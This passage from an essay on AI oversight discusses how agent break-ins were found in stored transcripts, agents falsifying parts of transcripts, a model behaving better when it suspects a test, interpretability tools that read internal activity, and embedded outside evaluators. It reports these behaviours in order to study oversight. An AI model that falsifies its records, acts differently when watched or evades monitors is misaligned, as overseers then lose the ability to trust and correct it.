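Outsiders had a part in every discovery in the table. Anthropic's staff found four of the break-ins, but another company's incident report led them to the first three, and preparing for an outside review led them to the fourth. These four discoveries are also the best recent evidence for Raji and colleagues' proposals.

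### Visible, prompt and tolerable

The argument from past faults applies less well to the break-ins than to the flattery. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by its first set of incidents, and neither had noticed anything. The evidence sat in stored transcripts, where somebody could have read it at any time, for about three months in the earliest of those cases and about seven months in the January one.

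Transcripts record what a model did and, usually, the reasoning it wrote down, so they are not quite outcomes or a view of the model's internals. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that safeguards the company already used in its products would have detected the attack. OpenAI says its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running on these tests, a gap that more interpretability research would not have fixed.

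However, a model can alter such evidence. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. The investigation relied on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The changes it found were all small, but it could not rule out having missed better falsifications. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of interpretability. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

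Written reasoning may also become less informative. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. There are already signs of this. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

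The most important question is whether future faults will be tolerable, and it is the one past cases help least to answer. Governments could at least refund the money Robodebt's victims had paid, but there is no remedy for a disaster that kills millions of people. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, though he did not base this on a formal model. Even someone who thinks the risk is a hundredth as large has a strong reason not to wait and see whether it happens.

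The main argument for searching transcripts and reporting near misses is that smaller failures will probably come first, as the 2026 break-ins did, and people can learn from them. This is a reasonable defence of outcome checks, but it depends on the assumption that a model that would do something terrible in real use will also do something noticeably bad in a test or a minor task. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would break that assumption.

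### Reading internal activity

There is some evidence that AI models behave better when they suspect a test. Henry describes how Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. It misbehaved in none, but said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. The researchers then altered its internal activity to suppress the pattern associated with that suspicion. Some alterations raised the rate of misconduct to as much as 8% or 9%, while random alterations had no such effect. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, and the altered model was still no worse than its predecessor. Even so, the original result of no misconduct overstated how well the model would behave when it did not suspect a test.

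Sonnet 4.5's suspicions appeared in its outputs, where a reader could have noticed them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool for detecting suspicions that a model does not write down. One copy of the model learns to turn a snapshot of internal activity into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the snapshot from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the original activity.

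In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the tool's texts showed signs 16% of the time that the model recognised the test, although the model never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the tool does not produce such texts at random. But there is no ground truth for what a model suspects, so nobody can calculate the tool's false positive rate as they can for a sepsis alert.

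Anthropic also tried the tool in an audit of a model with a hidden objective. Investigators without access to the training data identified the objective 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, a big improvement that still left most attempts unsuccessful. The tool's texts sometimes include invented details, and in May 2026 Anthropic considered the method too expensive for large-scale monitoring.

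By December, tools that turn a network's internal activity into text had become practical enough for Anthropic to base production monitors on them, but they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

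A weak monitor can still be worth having if it catches harmful actions that the others miss. Suppose agents take 100 harmful actions, and a monitor that checks their written reasoning catches 90, while a second that checks their internal activity catches only 30. The second adds nothing if all 30 are among the 90, but it might catch all ten that the first missed if it is especially good at detecting what agents leave out of their written reasoning. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, makes this kind of argument for using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. The argument depends on the two monitors failing in different cases, which someone would have to measure. Attackers can also defeat internal monitors. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which such a monitor ended up catching nothing, though the attackers had access to the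 monitor or control over the model's training.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders cannot measure any of this without access, which two developers have begun to provide. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

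monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, explain what Apollo Research wants evaluators to do with such access. AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies. The evaluators would test the developer's claims about those monitors, including that they cover all internal uses, would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and can themselves be trusted.

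An evaluator could test the claim about detection by having agents misbehave on purpose and counting how often the monitor catches them. This would validate the monitor externally, whether it uses transcripts or internal activity. A demand for validation need not count against interpretability, since interpretability tools can be validated too. However, planted misbehaviour may be easier to catch than natural misbehaviour, as it may have been in the hidden-objective audits.

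These arrangements meet Casper and colleagues' demand for access better than Raji and colleagues' demand for independence. Raji's and Birhane's teams both define an auditor under contract to the company as internal. The companies chose these evaluators and agreed on the terms with them, and no law requires a developer to renew the arrangement after an unwelcome report.
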